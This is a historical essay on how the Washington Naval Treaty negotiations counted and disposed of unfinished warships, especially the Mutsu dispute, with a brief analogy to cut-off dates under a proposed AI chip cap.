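# Unfinished Warships in the Washington Naval Treaty and Unfinished Orders under an AI Chip Cap

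## Half-built warships, ordered chips and the problem of a cut-off date

The Washington Naval Treaty was an agreement of 6 February 1922 in which the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy limited their largest warships. It came out of a conference that opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. Nakatani (2021), in *Washington Conference 1921-1922*, calls it the first naval disarmament treaty to put practical limits on the fleets of great powers. The limits fell mainly on capital ships, which means battleships and battlecruisers. (A battlecruiser carried guns of battleship size but gave up armour for speed.)

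Many of the ships in question were unfinished when the delegates met. Some were afloat without their guns, others were steel frames on a building slip, and four British ones were little more than signed contracts. The delegates therefore had to decide what counted as a ship before they could count ships and agree on a number.

When a limit begins on goods that take months or years to make, some will be unfinished on the cut-off date, and whoever writes the limit must decide what happens to them. If makers may complete whatever they have begun, they have a reason to begin as much as they can before that date. Stopping all unfinished work removes that incentive, but it imposes the largest loss on the party that has spent the most. Negotiators can also give credit for partial work, but then somebody has to measure how finished each item is, and the owner will usually have the best information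 and a motive to exaggerate.

A limit on AI chips would meet the same problem. An accelerator, or AI chip, is built for the calculations that train and run AI models, and it must be ordered, fabricated, shipped and installed before it does any work. A chip cap is an agreed upper limit on the accelerators, or the computing power, that a state or company may hold. Such a cap needs a cut-off date, on which holdings are counted and after which additions fall under the limit. Grandfathering means letting what existed or was already started before a rule continue under the old terms. No chip cap is in force as of late 2026, so claims about unfinished chips under a cap concern proposals, whereas claims about the warships can be checked against the historical record.

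### How a capital ship took shape around 1920

In the United States, Congress first authorised a ship and then appropriated the money for it, and years could pass before work began. The large American programme of 1916 set a deadline for starting its ships. Emergency wartime building delayed the work, and the Navy missed the deadline for part of the programme. Congress removed the deadline by an Act of 8 July 1919 (U.S. Naval Institute, 1938).

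The ships Congress had authorised could also change a good deal before construction began. The Naval Historical Center's *Lexington Class (CC-1 through CC-6)* reports that the 1916 design for the six battlecruisers in that programme displaced 34,300 tons and carried ten 14-inch guns. By 1919 the design displaced 43,500 tons and carried eight 16-inch guns. The yards laid no keels until mid-1920, about four years after the first design, though the war explains much of the delay.

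The contracts came next and went to many firms besides the shipyard. Guns were slow to make. *Britain at Work*, which describes British practice before the dreadnought era, explains that the Admiralty ordered them when the ship was laid down (when the yard placed the keel, the first part of the hull, on the slip), because the larger guns often took two years, almost as long as the ship itself. Armour makers received a separate order. Production was not much faster by the First World War. *Building a Battleship*, a 1917 newspaper article, allows up to two years for the mountings of the big guns and nearly three months for a single armour plate.

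Naval Gazing's *So You Want to Build a Battleship* (2019) describes how a hull was built, drawing mostly on British practice, which American yards broadly shared. The hull was built on a slip, a strip of firm ground that sloped towards the water at about three degrees. In the mould loft, skilled men turned the drawings into full-size wooden templates, and the workshops cut and bent plates and frames to match. Riveters then joined the pieces on the slip, starting with the keel, followed by the double bottom, the frames and plating of the sides, and finally a strong deck. In a well-run yard the hull could reach its upper deck in about six months, but the very large ships of 1920 took longer. Photographs on NavSource show workers still fitting part of the double bottom of one of the American battlecruisers at Philadelphia on 14 July 1921, some ten months after the keel was laid.

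A battleship was usually launched without its belt armour, machinery or turrets. Leaving them out made the hull lighter and easier to control as it slid into the water. The cranes over a slip could also typically lift no more than three to five tons, while the heavy cranes stood at the berth where the yard finished ships afloat.

Fitting out came next. According to *Britain at Work*, the yard completed the inner works, placed the armour, erected engines and boilers, closed the gaps in the decks and then took the guns aboard. Even the first dreadnoughts' turrets weighed 450 to 500 tons, so they had to go aboard in sections. The makers first assembled each turret in a pit ashore to find faults while they could still correct them. This step often took 9 to 12 months and was one of the main limits on building speed, according to a later instalment from Naval Gazing (2019). After trials, the navy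 commissioned the ship, or took it into service.

The British dreadnought Vanguard took 23 months to build, from keel laying to commissioning. *Building Battleships*, a newspaper report from the time the ship was completed, treats this as unusually short. The ships of the early 1920s were much bigger. Forecasts from 1921 gave about three years for the leading Japanese battlecruisers and about four for most of the American ones.

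Keel-laying was the official start of construction, but a navy could choose how much work to do before it. When the Royal Navy built Dreadnought, Admiral Fisher had far more work than usual done before the ceremony, because a very short official building time would bring prestige. Under a treaty that spared every ship with a keel, a government could have done the opposite and rushed to hold the ceremony with very little steel ready.

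A ship's appearance on the slip was a poor guide to how much had been spent on it. Voting to build a ship cost almost nothing. The large bills came once the contracts for guns, armour and engines were under way, so most of the money was probably spent between keel-laying and the later part of fitting out. The 1917 article estimates that a dreadnought took about 7.2 million man-hours to build. The turbines took 1.85 million of these, or roughly a quarter, and much of that work was done in engine shops while the hull was still a shell. The American accounts also show heavy spending before launch. By November 1921 the United States had spent about $330 million on fifteen unfinished capital ships, an average of $22 million each, and thirteen of them were still on the slip.

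### What the three navies had under way in autumn 1921

The American programme was the largest under way. In December 1920 Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, printed an Admiralty answer listing ten battleships and six battlecruisers under the 1916 programme. All sixteen were under construction, along with one battleship from the 1915 programme. Two of the battleships entered service in 1921. That left nine battleships, two of them afloat, and six battlecruisers, which matches the count in the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

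Japan was working towards an "eight-eight" fleet of eight modern battleships and eight modern battlecruisers. According to a February 1921 list in Hansard (1921), the battleship Nagato was just complete, Mutsu was due in the middle of that year, and Tosa and Kaga were due in 1923. The battlecruisers Akagi and Amagi were due at the end of 1923. The other four battleships and six battlecruisers were still only planned.

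Britain's new warships existed mostly on paper. It had ordered four very large battlecruisers, which the Admiralty called G3, a few weeks before the conference opened. Navy General Board, a naval history site, maintains that Britain formalised the orders only to have something to bargain away and that the Treasury never meant to fund the ships. Bargaining may not have been the only motive, since the 1921 naval estimates had already planned for them. Either way, the timing helped Britain, because the four contracts made the ships technically "under construction" on the day the talks began.

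The battlecruisers show the spread best because all three countries had them on order. The table's American keel dates come from the Naval Historical Center. Its completion dates for the American ships are Admiralty forecasts in Hansard (1921), given with a warning that no accurate forecast was possible.

| Battlecruiser | Yard | Keel laid | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | Newport News | August 1920 | about end of 1924 |
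| Saratoga | Camden | September 1920 | about end of 1924 |
| Constitution | Philadelphia | September 1920 | about end of 1924 |
| United States | Philadelphia | September 1920 | about end of 1924 |
| Lexington | Quincy | January 1921 | about end of 1924 |
| Ranger | Newport News | June 1921 | end of 1924 or later |
| Akagi | Kure | December 1920 | end of 1923 |
| Amagi | Yokosuka | December 1920 | end of 1923 |
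| Atago | Kobe | 22 November 1921 | December 1924 |
| Takao | Nagasaki | 19 December 1921 | December 1924 |
| Four G3 ships | British yards | none | none fixed |

Japanese yards laid the keels of Atago and Takao after the conference had opened, while delegates in Washington were discussing whether anyone should build such ships.

The choice of test decides who keeps what when programmes are this uneven. If each navy could have kept every hull already afloat when the conference opened, the United States would have saved two of its fifteen ships. A keel-laying test would have saved all fifteen, but none of Britain's four. A test based on signed contracts would have saved the British ships too. Atago and Takao would have failed a keel-laying test on 12 November but passed it by the new year.

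### Why each government wanted to stop paying

All three governments were looking for a way out of the expense, for somewhat different reasons.

The United States could best afford the naval race, but its wartime boom had given way to a deep recession. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, describe an electorate that wanted less military spending and in 1920 turned against President Wilson's agenda, including his 1919 proposal to add more than 50 first-line vessels to the fleet. His successor, Warren Harding, saw political advantage in arms limitation. Senator William Borah of Idaho loudly pressed for it, and others argued that the money for capital ships would do more good at home.

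Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on the navy, and the size of its programme was driving up the price of ships and guns. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, led the delegation to Washington. Nakatani explains that he defended a treaty as good for Japan's finances and its relations with the United States. According to the National WWII Museum, he also saw a military gain, because if Japan accepted limits, the Americans would have to shrink the fleet that threatened it. Many of his officers protested vigorously, but he overruled them.

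Britain still had the largest navy but was about to lose that position. Capistrano (2022), in *Far Eastern questions*, a doctoral thesis based on British archives, finds that the country could not afford to match the projected American and Japanese expansion combined, as its traditional "two-power standard" required. In Nakatani's account, the worst outcome for London was a continued race in which the Royal Navy came third. Capistrano also shows that British diplomats linked naval limits to the future of their alliance with Japan and to trade in China, and that by the summer of 1921 they doubted that any of these questions could be settled separately.

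Nakatani says that a treaty appeared to be the only rational choice for any of the three governments. That probably overstates how united each government was, as the quarrel in the Japanese delegation suggests, but it fairly describes their finances.

In his opening speech, which the Senate printed in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, the American Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes explained why none of them just stopped. Abandoning the programmes meant a heavy loss on money already spent, but continuing meant that rivals would build ships to match, and more would follow. No power could fairly bear the loss alone, so they had to stop together, and to share the loss fairly they needed a common measure of what each was giving up. Hughes held that this measure had to include "the extent of construction already effected" in ships still on the slips or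 fitting out.

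## The American offer of November 1921 and how it counted unfinished ships

Charles Evans Hughes made the American offer in his opening speech on 12 November 1921, when most of his audience expected a ceremony. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes his detailed plan, which named the ships each navy would stop building and the older ones it would scrap. Scrapping a ship meant making it permanently unfit for combat, by methods Hughes left for later agreement. The British naval staff met at once to study the plan, according to a cable in *Disarmament*, from the online New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

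Hughes was specific because earlier talks on arms limitation had failed. At The Hague in 1899 and again in 1907, governments had passed resolutions in favour of further study. Hughes described these failures at length and told the delegates that the time for investigations and statistics was over.

Hughes proposed to stop all capital-ship building at once, even on ships that were more than 80 per cent complete, and to begin no more during a naval holiday of at least ten years. He rejected the mildest limit, which would have let every navy finish its current ships and restricted only later ones, because he expected rivals to respond to any ship that went ahead. In the speech printed in Harding and Hughes, he argued that each power was as free to compete as the next, so the race would last as long as somebody could pay for it. He also rejected rules about how to compete, because "if competition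 continues, its regulation is impracticable".

This is a strong argument against letting navies finish every ship they had started, but a weaker one against a short agreed list of exceptions, because rivals who have accepted the list have less reason to build new ships in response.

British experts soon found a fault in the ten-year building holiday. According to a cable of 1 December in Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*, the ships Britain would keep were due for replacement long before most of the American ones. When the holiday ended, Britain could claim twelve new ships, against four for the United States and one for Japan. The advantage would then alternate between Britain and the United States at intervals of five and ten years. The Americans acknowledged the problem, and the experts began to consider letting navies build two ships every three years instead.

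### What each navy would give up

The offer covered the United States, Britain and Japan. Hughes postponed the French and Italian allowances because the war had left their fleets in an unusual state. He measured the other three fleets by the tonnage of their capital ships, and the table shows what each would lose and keep. The figures for unfinished ships are what they would have displaced when complete.

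| Navy | Unfinished ships given up | Older ships scrapped | Ships kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 18 (500,650 tons) |
| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 22 (604,450 tons) |
| Japan | 7 (288,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 10 (299,700 tons) |

(The figure for Japan's seven ships may contain a slip, since the offer's own totals imply 289,100 tons.)

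Under the offer, the United States would have given up about 123 tons of unfinished ships for every 100 tons it kept in its battle fleet. The figure was 96 tons for Japan and 28 for Britain. The fifteen unfinished American ships were also much larger than the eighteen the country would have kept, averaging 41,200 tons against about 27,800.

Counting unfinished ships at their completed tonnage exaggerates what the Americans would actually have destroyed, because much of that steel was not yet in place. The $330 million they had already spent is a more concrete measure, but that money was gone whatever the conference decided. The United States stood to lose the chance to finish the ships for the remaining cost, which was worth most for the ships nearest completion. The battleship West Virginia, for example, was launched on 19 November, a week after the speech. Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*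 reports that she had cost $15 million so far and needed another $10 million. Scrapping her meant giving up a $25 million battleship that the Navy could have had for $10 million more. Finishing a battlecruiser that was little more than a keel would have cost nearly its full price, so for a government short of money, cancelling it was mostly a saving.

Newspapers summed up the plan as the destruction of 66 capital ships totalling 1,878,043 tons. The two numbers do not match. The plan's lists add up to 70 ships, and the only obvious way to reach 66 is to leave out the four British ships that existed as contracts, but the tonnage total includes their 172,000 tons.

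### Where a Japanese ship began to count

Japan had capital ships at every stage from plan to launch, and Hughes listed them by stage:

- **Not laid down:** the battleships Kii, Owari, No. 7 and No. 8, and battlecruisers Nos. 5 to 8. Japan would abandon these plans.
- **Not laid down, but with some material assembled:** the battlecruisers Atago and Takao. Japan would scrap them.
- **Building:** the battleships Tosa and Kaga and the battlecruisers Amagi and Akagi. Japan would scrap them.
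- **Launched:** the battleship Mutsu. Japan would scrap her too, though Japanese newspapers insisted that she was already in commission, and the next stage of the talks turned on her.

The eight ships in the first group added nothing to Japan's total. Under the plan, that total covered existing ships, ships with a keel, and ships "for which material has been assembled". A Japanese ship therefore began to count once its steel was in the yard, which could be some time before its keel was laid. But the plan counted the full tonnage of the four British battlecruisers because Britain had spent money on them. A government can spend money on a ship before any steel for it arrives, so the British test was probably easier to meet.

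Hughes could use a loose definition because counting a ship among the sacrifices did not let anyone keep it. A generous definition only made a country's contribution look larger. Japanese yards laid the keels of Atago and Takao after the conference opened, but this would have done Japan little good for the same reason, as Hughes had already listed both ships by name.

A navy might also have tried to save an unfinished ship by selling it. The plan barred the powers from disposing of a warship in any way that let it join another navy, and from acquiring warships abroad. It also barred their yards from building warships for foreign buyers.

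### Smaller warships could be finished

Hughes proposed a much gentler rule for cruisers, destroyers, submarines and aircraft carriers. It grandfathered any ship whose keel had been laid by 11 November 1921, which meant the navy could finish it. The cut-off fell one day before the speech, so no government could qualify more ships by laying keels after hearing the terms.

Each type of ship also had a tonnage ceiling. The United States and Britain could each have 450,000 tons of cruisers, flotilla leaders (large destroyers) and destroyers, 90,000 tons of submarines and 80,000 tons of carriers. Japan was allowed 60 per cent of their tonnage for each. A navy below a ceiling could keep building until it reached the limit, and a navy above one did not have to scrap the excess until it began replacing old ships.

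Hughes did not explain why he treated the two groups so differently. He did say that competition in naval programmes was the core of the problem, and that capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of a navy's strength, with the smaller ships in reasonable proportion to it. On that view, a few extra destroyers would not set off another round of building. The ceilings also made the exception safer, because a cruiser finished under the old terms counted against its navy's allowance and would over time take the place of a new ship.

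He proposed no limit on naval aircraft. According to the plan, a limit was impracticable because builders could readily adapt some types of commercial aircraft for naval use.

The surprise date worked because nobody knew that a count was coming, an advantage that a second conference would not have. The signed treaty did not limit the number of light cruisers, and a 1922 article reproduced by Maritime History of the Great Lakes compared how many Japan and the United States would have. Japan was keeping 18 and building 15 more, while the United States was keeping 12 and building 10 more. The writer expected the next conference in about 1929 and warned that Japan would have an overwhelming advantage if delegates again started from existing strength.

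### Counting half a ship

Hughes proposed scrapping every unfinished capital ship, however complete each one was. He used percentages of completion to justify the ratio between the fleets that remained. He offered 10 to 10 to 6 for the United States, Britain and Japan, which newspapers usually wrote as 5-5-3, and argued that it reflected their existing strength. That strength included unfinished ships in proportion to the work already done on them. According to the cable in *The Naval Ratio*, a ship that was fifty per cent complete counted as half a ship of her size.

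In symbols, a navy's strength is

$S = F + \sum_i p_i T_i$

where $F$ is the tonnage of its finished capital ships, $T_i$ is the tonnage an unfinished ship will have when complete, and $p_i$ is its percentage of completion.

It is hard to determine $p_i$, as the 32,600-ton battleship Washington shows. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922* puts her at nearly 76 per cent complete when work stopped on 8 February 1922, so she would count as about 24,800 tons. But an official statement of 15 December 1921, printed in Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*, had described Colorado and Washington as about 90 per cent complete. At that figure Washington would count as about 29,300 tons, a difference of about 4,500 tons. A ship under construction would not normally become less complete between December and February, so either one figure was wrong or they measured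 different things.

The answer also depends on whether one measures completion by money spent or work done. By cost, West Virginia was 60 per cent complete at her launch, with $15 million of $25 million spent. Four months later a naval committee found her 80 per cent complete, according to Papers Past's *U.S.A. Battleship*. Some of that difference may be real progress, but the share of money spent on a ship can easily differ from the share of work finished.

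The effect is much larger for whole fleets. The tonnages in the next table come from the American offer, and finished ships include the older ones due for scrapping. The completion percentages are invented to illustrate the method, and each is an average over all of a navy's unfinished ships.

| How unfinished ships count | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the United States |
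|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 728,390 | 459,528 | 63% |
| Both navies' ships 40% complete | 975,590 | 574,768 | 59% |
| American ships 50%, Japanese 30% | 1,037,390 | 545,958 | 53% |
| American ships 30%, Japanese 50% | 913,790 | 603,578 | 66% |
| All ships counted as if finished | 1,346,390 | 747,628 | 56% |

Counting unfinished ships generally helps the United States, because it had more than twice Japan's tonnage under construction. But swapping the two completion figures changes the result by 13 points.

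Later in November, Hughes sent the American ambassador in Tokyo a telegram, published by the U.S. State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He explained that the United States had not chosen a ratio for Japan and had only taken the fleets as they stood, with a proper allowance for work already done. On that basis, he wrote, the ratio "would be nearer 10–5 than 10–6", and the Americans had offered 10 to 6 "to be very liberal".

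That claim is hard to reproduce from the tonnages in the offer. "Nearer 10 to 5" means that Japan's tonnage must be below 55 per cent of America's. If every finished ship counts and the two navies' unfinished ships were equally advanced, Japan's percentage never falls that low, however complete the unfinished ships were. Hughes's figure then requires the unfinished American ships to have been further along than the Japanese ones. Leaving out the older ships due for scrapping makes his figure easier to reach, but both navies' unfinished ships would still have to be about 47 per cent complete on average. Some of the American battleships were well past that point, but the six battlecruisers, which made up a large part of the tonnage, were mostly three years from completion. Hughes may have been right on his advisers' figures, but the claim depended heavily on which old ships they counted and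 how complete they judged the new ones to be.

### Japan's objections

Japan quickly accepted the plan in principle and then contested the ratio. Katō Tomosaburō first argued from geography. In a press statement that Hughes quoted to his ambassador, Katō asked for slightly more than 60 per cent of the other navies' general tonnage. He added that Japan might want to come close to equality in strictly defensive types of ship.

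This objection rested on Japan's needs, not on how ships were counted. Hughes replied that ratios based on national needs would lead straight back to competitive building. His reluctance to discuss needs is understandable, because any government can exaggerate them and there is no obvious way to check.

The second objection was to the method itself. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the Japanese delegation initially put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147 to 100 to 70.5. Naval officers from the three countries then met informally to review the American calculations. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) records that Hughes told the French ambassador on 5 December that the officers had found no important difference in the figures. They did seem to disagree, he said,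 about whether ships under construction should count.

Hughes, speaking for the United States, argued that unfinished ships should count towards a navy's existing strength, even though a hull on a slip cannot fight. He said his government could not ignore what it had already built, which was "manifestly a part of her naval strength". This was a good argument, because if the conference failed, the navies would presumably go back to building and the American ships would be at sea within a few years. A ratio calculated without them would then be out of date.

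How much an unfinished ship should count therefore depends partly on whether its owner would finish it. The American position was weak on this point, because voters wanted lower military spending and Congress would have had to keep paying for several more years. Percentage of completion measures the work already done and does not show how likely the rest is. A ship that is 30 per cent complete might be at sea in three years or might never be finished. But an expert can inspect how much of a ship has been built, while three governments were unlikely to agree on whether Congress would keep paying.

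Each side preferred the method that gave the ratio it already wanted. Japanese naval planners demanded at least 70 per cent of American strength, and American planners would accept no more than 60, according to The National Interest. Leaving out unfinished ships put Japan at 70.5 per cent by its own delegation's figures, while including them put it below 60 by Hughes's. It is hard to believe that either side chose its method on principle alone, though this does not make either method wrong.

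Britain had more to lose from the American method than Japan did. On the Japanese figures, Britain's existing fleet was nearly 50 percent larger than the American one, yet the offer gave the two navies equal allowances for future replacements. Britain's four battlecruisers hardly helped, because they had no keels yet and were close to zero percent complete. The British delegation still accepted the main lines of the offer, because the navy expected to lose its lead in older ships and so the lead was not worth much.

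By 1 December the question had passed from the experts to Hughes, Katō and the chief British delegate, Arthur Balfour. A cable of that date in Papers Past reports that it had become a matter of principle for the three men. Officials in Tokyo told the United Press, an American news agency, that Katō had orders to hold out for 70 per cent whatever the consequences. Katō denied receiving such orders.

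### Guns and engines made in advance

Hughes also had to consider ships that nobody had started. His plan barred navies from laying the keel of a replacement capital ship until ten years after signing. That rule alone would not have been enough, because much of the slowest work, on guns and turbines, happened away from the slip. A navy could have stockpiled guns, turbines and armour in the last years of the ban, then laid a keel on the first permitted day and finished well ahead of a rival that had waited.

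The plan tried to prevent this by banning prefabrication. No power could make parts for a replacement capital ship, "including parts of hulls, engines, and ordnance", before the date it authorised that ship. A matching rule covered the smaller warships. Each government would give the others a list of such parts and tell them when it authorised a ship, laid the keel and finished the work.

Authorisation was a sensible place to draw the line in that it came before the contracts and, in the United States, required a public Act of Congress, which a rival could hardly miss. But authorising a ship cost little, and the plan set no earliest date for doing it. A government could apparently have authorised its replacements years ahead and then legally made their guns while it waited to lay the keels.

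The plan would also have been hard to enforce, because it relied on lists and notices and did not provide for inspections. Navies needed spare guns for the ships they kept, and an observer outside a foundry could not easily have told a spare gun from one meant for a future battleship.

New Zealand's delegate wrote in his official report, held by the National Library of New Zealand, that the conference adopted the "main and essential features" of the American proposals. However, the final treaty's articles and replacement rules contain nothing like the proposed ban on parts, and it is unclear why the delegates dropped it. They may have thought it too hard to tell spares from stockpiles, but that is a guess.

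## The dispute over the battleship Mutsu

Mutsu was a Japanese battleship of 33,800 tons, the newer sister of Nagato. Hughes had listed her for scrapping as an unfinished ship, but the Japanese argued that she was already in commission. Histories of the ship usually date her commissioning to 24 October 1921, nineteen days before Hughes spoke. Japanese newspapers compared her with the American battleship California, which had also entered service that year and would be kept by the United States.

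Both sides could have had their facts right. A navy can commission a ship before dockyard workers have finished it, and press reports in early December put Mutsu at 98 per cent complete without explaining what work remained.

The dispute made little difference to Hughes's count of naval strength, in which Mutsu came to 33,124 tons if she was 98 per cent complete and 33,800 tons if she was finished. But his scrapping rule made no allowance for partial completion, so whether it required the whole ship to be scrapped depended on the last 2 per cent of the work.

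The naval experts could not settle the matter because they disagreed over whether unfinished ships should count, which inspecting Mutsu could not have resolved. According to the memorandum published by the U.S. State Department, Hughes was still waiting to hear from Tokyo when he spoke to the French ambassador on 5 December.

*Navy General Board* dates the deadlock over Mutsu to 30 November and says the delegates had accepted the 5-5-3 ratio by then. Hughes's remark to the ambassador suggests that Tokyo had not yet confirmed it. The *New Zealand Herald* of 16 December, held by Papers Past, carried a Tokyo despatch reporting that the Foreign Office had officially announced acceptance of the ratio.

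Mutsu was Japan's latest and greatest ship, and Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, thought the Japanese were justified in objecting to her destruction. Popular histories often add that Japanese schoolchildren gave money towards building her. Such gifts would have made her awkward to scrap, but it is hard to tell how large they were or how much they influenced Katō.

### Why the Battle of Jutland became the dividing line

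The American offer left each navy with one very recent capital ship: Maryland for the United States, Hood for Britain and Nagato for Japan. If Japan kept Mutsu, it would have two.

Japan offered to scrap Settsu, a ten-year-old battleship of roughly 21,000 tons, in exchange for keeping Mutsu. On the figures in the American offer, the swap would have raised Japan's fleet tonnage only from 60 per cent of the American total to about 62 per cent. In his official statement of 15 December, printed in Papers Past, Hughes acknowledged that the tonnage difference was small but said the difference in "efficiency" was considerable.

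By efficiency he meant roughly how well a ship would fight for her size. The delegates needed a quick way to judge this, so they asked whether a ship was "post-Jutland", meaning that her designers had been able to use the lessons of the Battle of Jutland, fought between the British and German fleets on 31 May and 1 June 1916. Three British battlecruisers blew up in the battle, and designers afterwards paid much more attention to protection, especially against shells that fell steeply onto a ship's decks. According to Navy General Board, the three men began using this test at their meeting on 12 December.

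The test was simple enough for politicians to apply but imprecise. Hood was hard to classify from the start, because her designers had begun work before the battle and changed the plans after it. The number of American post-Jutland ships was also open to dispute. The treaty's replacement tables give the United States three once it had finished the two it was allowed to complete. But in December 1922 Leo Amery, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, told Parliament that under the treaty the Americans would have three such ships completed and two more under construction, five in all (Hansard, 1922). He was presumably also counting Tennessee and California.

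Hughes's original offer in November would have left each of the three navies with one post-Jutland ship. Keeping Mutsu would have given Japan two, against one each for the others. The final bargain gave the United States three, Britain three (including Hood) and Japan two. Hughes said that he was preserving the relative strength of the fleets, and in total tonnage he roughly was. But in post-Jutland ships, Japan ended up one behind the United States, when his first offer would have left them equal.

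### The talks of 12 to 14 December

Hughes, Balfour and Katō met privately, and Maurice Hankey, secretary to the British delegation, took notes. Navy General Board, which draws on his memoranda, places the meetings in Hughes's home, but the titles of the memoranda for 13 and 14 December place those two days' meetings at the State Department.

On 12 December Hughes warned that if Japan kept Mutsu, the United States and Britain would "have to build".

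The next day they discussed what each would build. Hughes proposed that the United States finish two battleships already afloat, Colorado and Washington. Balfour protested that Britain had nothing comparable. He argued that Hood did not count because her builders had altered an older design as far as they could, and she was not the ship they would have designed after Jutland. He asked to build two of the four G3 battlecruisers and offered to scrap extra old ships because the new ones were so large.

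Katō had no instructions from Tokyo on this point, but he was "willing personally to take the risk of giving his assent". Navy General Board infers that Japan wanted Mutsu to counter the United States and was not much worried about Britain. That is plausible, but Katō also had a simpler reason to agree. He was about to get the ship he wanted, and a quarrel over British battlecruisers could have lost him the deal.

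Hughes refused the G3s. The American offer had listed them at 43,000 tons each, and two of them would have upset the equality he wanted between the British and American fleets. He pressed for a limit of 35,000 tons on any new British ship. Balfour replied that Britain's older ships were inferior and that Britain needed the extra tonnage to make up for them. Hughes had the stronger position because Britain was less able to afford a new naval race if the talks failed.

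They met again at about four o'clock on 14 December and continued into the evening. Balfour offered to scrap four battleships of the King George V class in return for two G3s, although Britain had only three left because a mine had sunk the fourth early in the war. Hughes asked for the battlecruiser Tiger as well. Balfour eventually gave up the G3s. Britain would build two ships of 35,000 tons and scrap the three King George Vs and Erin, a similar battleship that a British yard had built for the Ottoman Empire and that Britain had taken over in 1914.

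Hughes read the terms to a subcommittee of the conference on 15 December and then announced them to the press. The list changed slightly before the signing. A cable in Papers Past names Erin among the four British ships, but the treaty lists the battleship Thunderer instead.

### What the bargain did to the totals

The treaty lists the tonnage of every ship each navy could keep, so anyone can check the exchange. The tonnage given below for Settsu is approximate and does not come from the treaty.

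| Navy | Kept, finished or built | Scrapped in exchange | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Two ships of the West Virginia class (65,200 tons) | Delaware and North Dakota (40,000 tons) | +25,200 |
| Britain | Two new ships (70,000 tons) | Thunderer, King George V, Ajax and Centurion (91,500 tons) | −21,500 |
| Japan | Mutsu (33,800 tons) | Settsu (about 21,000 tons) | about +13,000 |

For the United States the sum is

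$500{,}650 + 2 \times 32{,}600 - 2 \times 20{,}000 = 525{,}850$ tons,

and for Britain it is

$580{,}450 + 2 \times 35{,}000 - (22{,}500 + 3 \times 23{,}000) = 558{,}950$ tons.

Compared with the original offer, American tonnage rose by 5 per cent and British tonnage fell by nearly 4 per cent. The American and Japanese fleets stayed at 18 and 10 capital ships, while the British fleet dropped from 22 to 20. Together, the three navies would have two fewer ships and only a little over 1 per cent more tonnage.

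The December announcement had given different British totals, a fall from 604,450 tons to 582,050. Its starting figure is 24,000 tons higher than the treaty's for almost the same ships, evidently because the method of measurement had changed. According to the announcement, a new British ship of 35,000 tons by the British method would be 37,000 tons by the American one. The treaty later avoided this problem by using a common measure, standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water.

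Even after the exchange, Britain had more tonnage than the United States. Hughes accepted the excess because many of the British ships were older. In May 1922 the British government told Parliament that keeping Mutsu had disturbed the balance, that the Americans had then felt bound to finish two ships, and that Britain had "no alternative" but to build two if the ratios were to hold (Hansard, 1922). Britain did not need new ships to maintain its tonnage ratio, since on the December figures it could have built nothing, kept all 22 of its old ships and still had 78,600 tons more than the United States. The government's argument works only if the balance is measured in post-Jutland ships.

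Salmond pointed out that the new ships would also reduce unemployment in Britain and keep its shipbuilding industry from collapsing during the ten-year holiday. He admitted that the expense was great but thought the added security would be worth it.

British yards laid down the pair at the end of 1922 as Nelson and Rodney. They carried 16-inch guns, the largest the treaty allowed, and entered service in 1927, two years later than the treaty's table scheduled. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* predicted that they would be the largest warships afloat except for Hood, followed by Nagato and Mutsu and then the two American ships. Balfour had failed to get his battlecruisers, but Britain was the only one of the three powers allowed to begin new capital ships during the holiday.

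### Why the Americans finished West Virginia

Hughes had announced that the United States would finish Colorado and Washington, but it finished Colorado and West Virginia. Article II of the treaty allows "two ships of the West Virginia class now under construction" without naming them, and a separate table lists Washington among the ships to scrap.

Navy General Board reports that Hughes suggested the change himself, arguing that the Navy should finish the ship on which it had spent the most. A newspaper cable of 16 December in Papers Past gives a similar reason, describing West Virginia as cheaper to keep and possibly ready sooner.

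Strictly, the choice should have depended on the cost of the remaining work, not the money already spent. For two ships of the same design, the one that has had more spent on it usually costs less to finish. But different yards were building West Virginia and Washington, and if one yard was more expensive, its ship could have had more spent on it and still cost more to finish.

The completion figures do not clearly show whether Washington or West Virginia was nearer completion. Washington was launched on 1 September 1921, eleven weeks before West Virginia, which would suggest that her hull was further along. But later estimates put Washington at nearly 76 per cent complete and West Virginia at 80. The two estimates were separated by about a month of further work, so the ships may have been almost equally complete.

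The lower figure for Washington is more believable than the 90 per cent that Hughes had announced in December. It refers to the ship's state when the yard stopped work. Hughes gave a round number for two ships at once, and he had every reason to make the exception he was presenting look small. Ninety per cent seems high even for Colorado, which did not enter service until August 1923, twenty months after Hughes's announcement, although a slow yard or a shortage of money could explain part of that delay.

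The other powers had agreed to two ships of a class, so the United States could pick whichever pair suited it. The choice made no difference to Japan or Britain, because the ships had the same tonnage and guns. The Navy used Washington as a target and sank her in 1924.

### Was the exception worth its price?

In a November telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo, published by the U.S. State Department, Hughes had said that the powers could only compete in building or stop where they were. The Mutsu bargain counts against that claim, because the three powers did neither. But it supports his warning that rivals would respond to any ship that went ahead. Within three days, Japan's claim to one almost finished ship led to an American claim to two that still needed a good deal of work, which led to a British claim to two whose keels had not been laid.

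The Spectator (1921) reported that on 16 December, the day after the announcement, French delegates also claimed the right to build new ships during the holiday. They wanted ten battleships of 35,000 tons each, or 350,000 tons in total, twice the 175,000 that the treaty eventually allowed France. The Spectator was not sure that they meant the claim seriously. Mutsu was not the only cause, since the French wanted a fleet as strong as Japan's and would probably have objected to their allowance anyway. But Britain had just received permission to build, which made it harder to tell France that nobody could.

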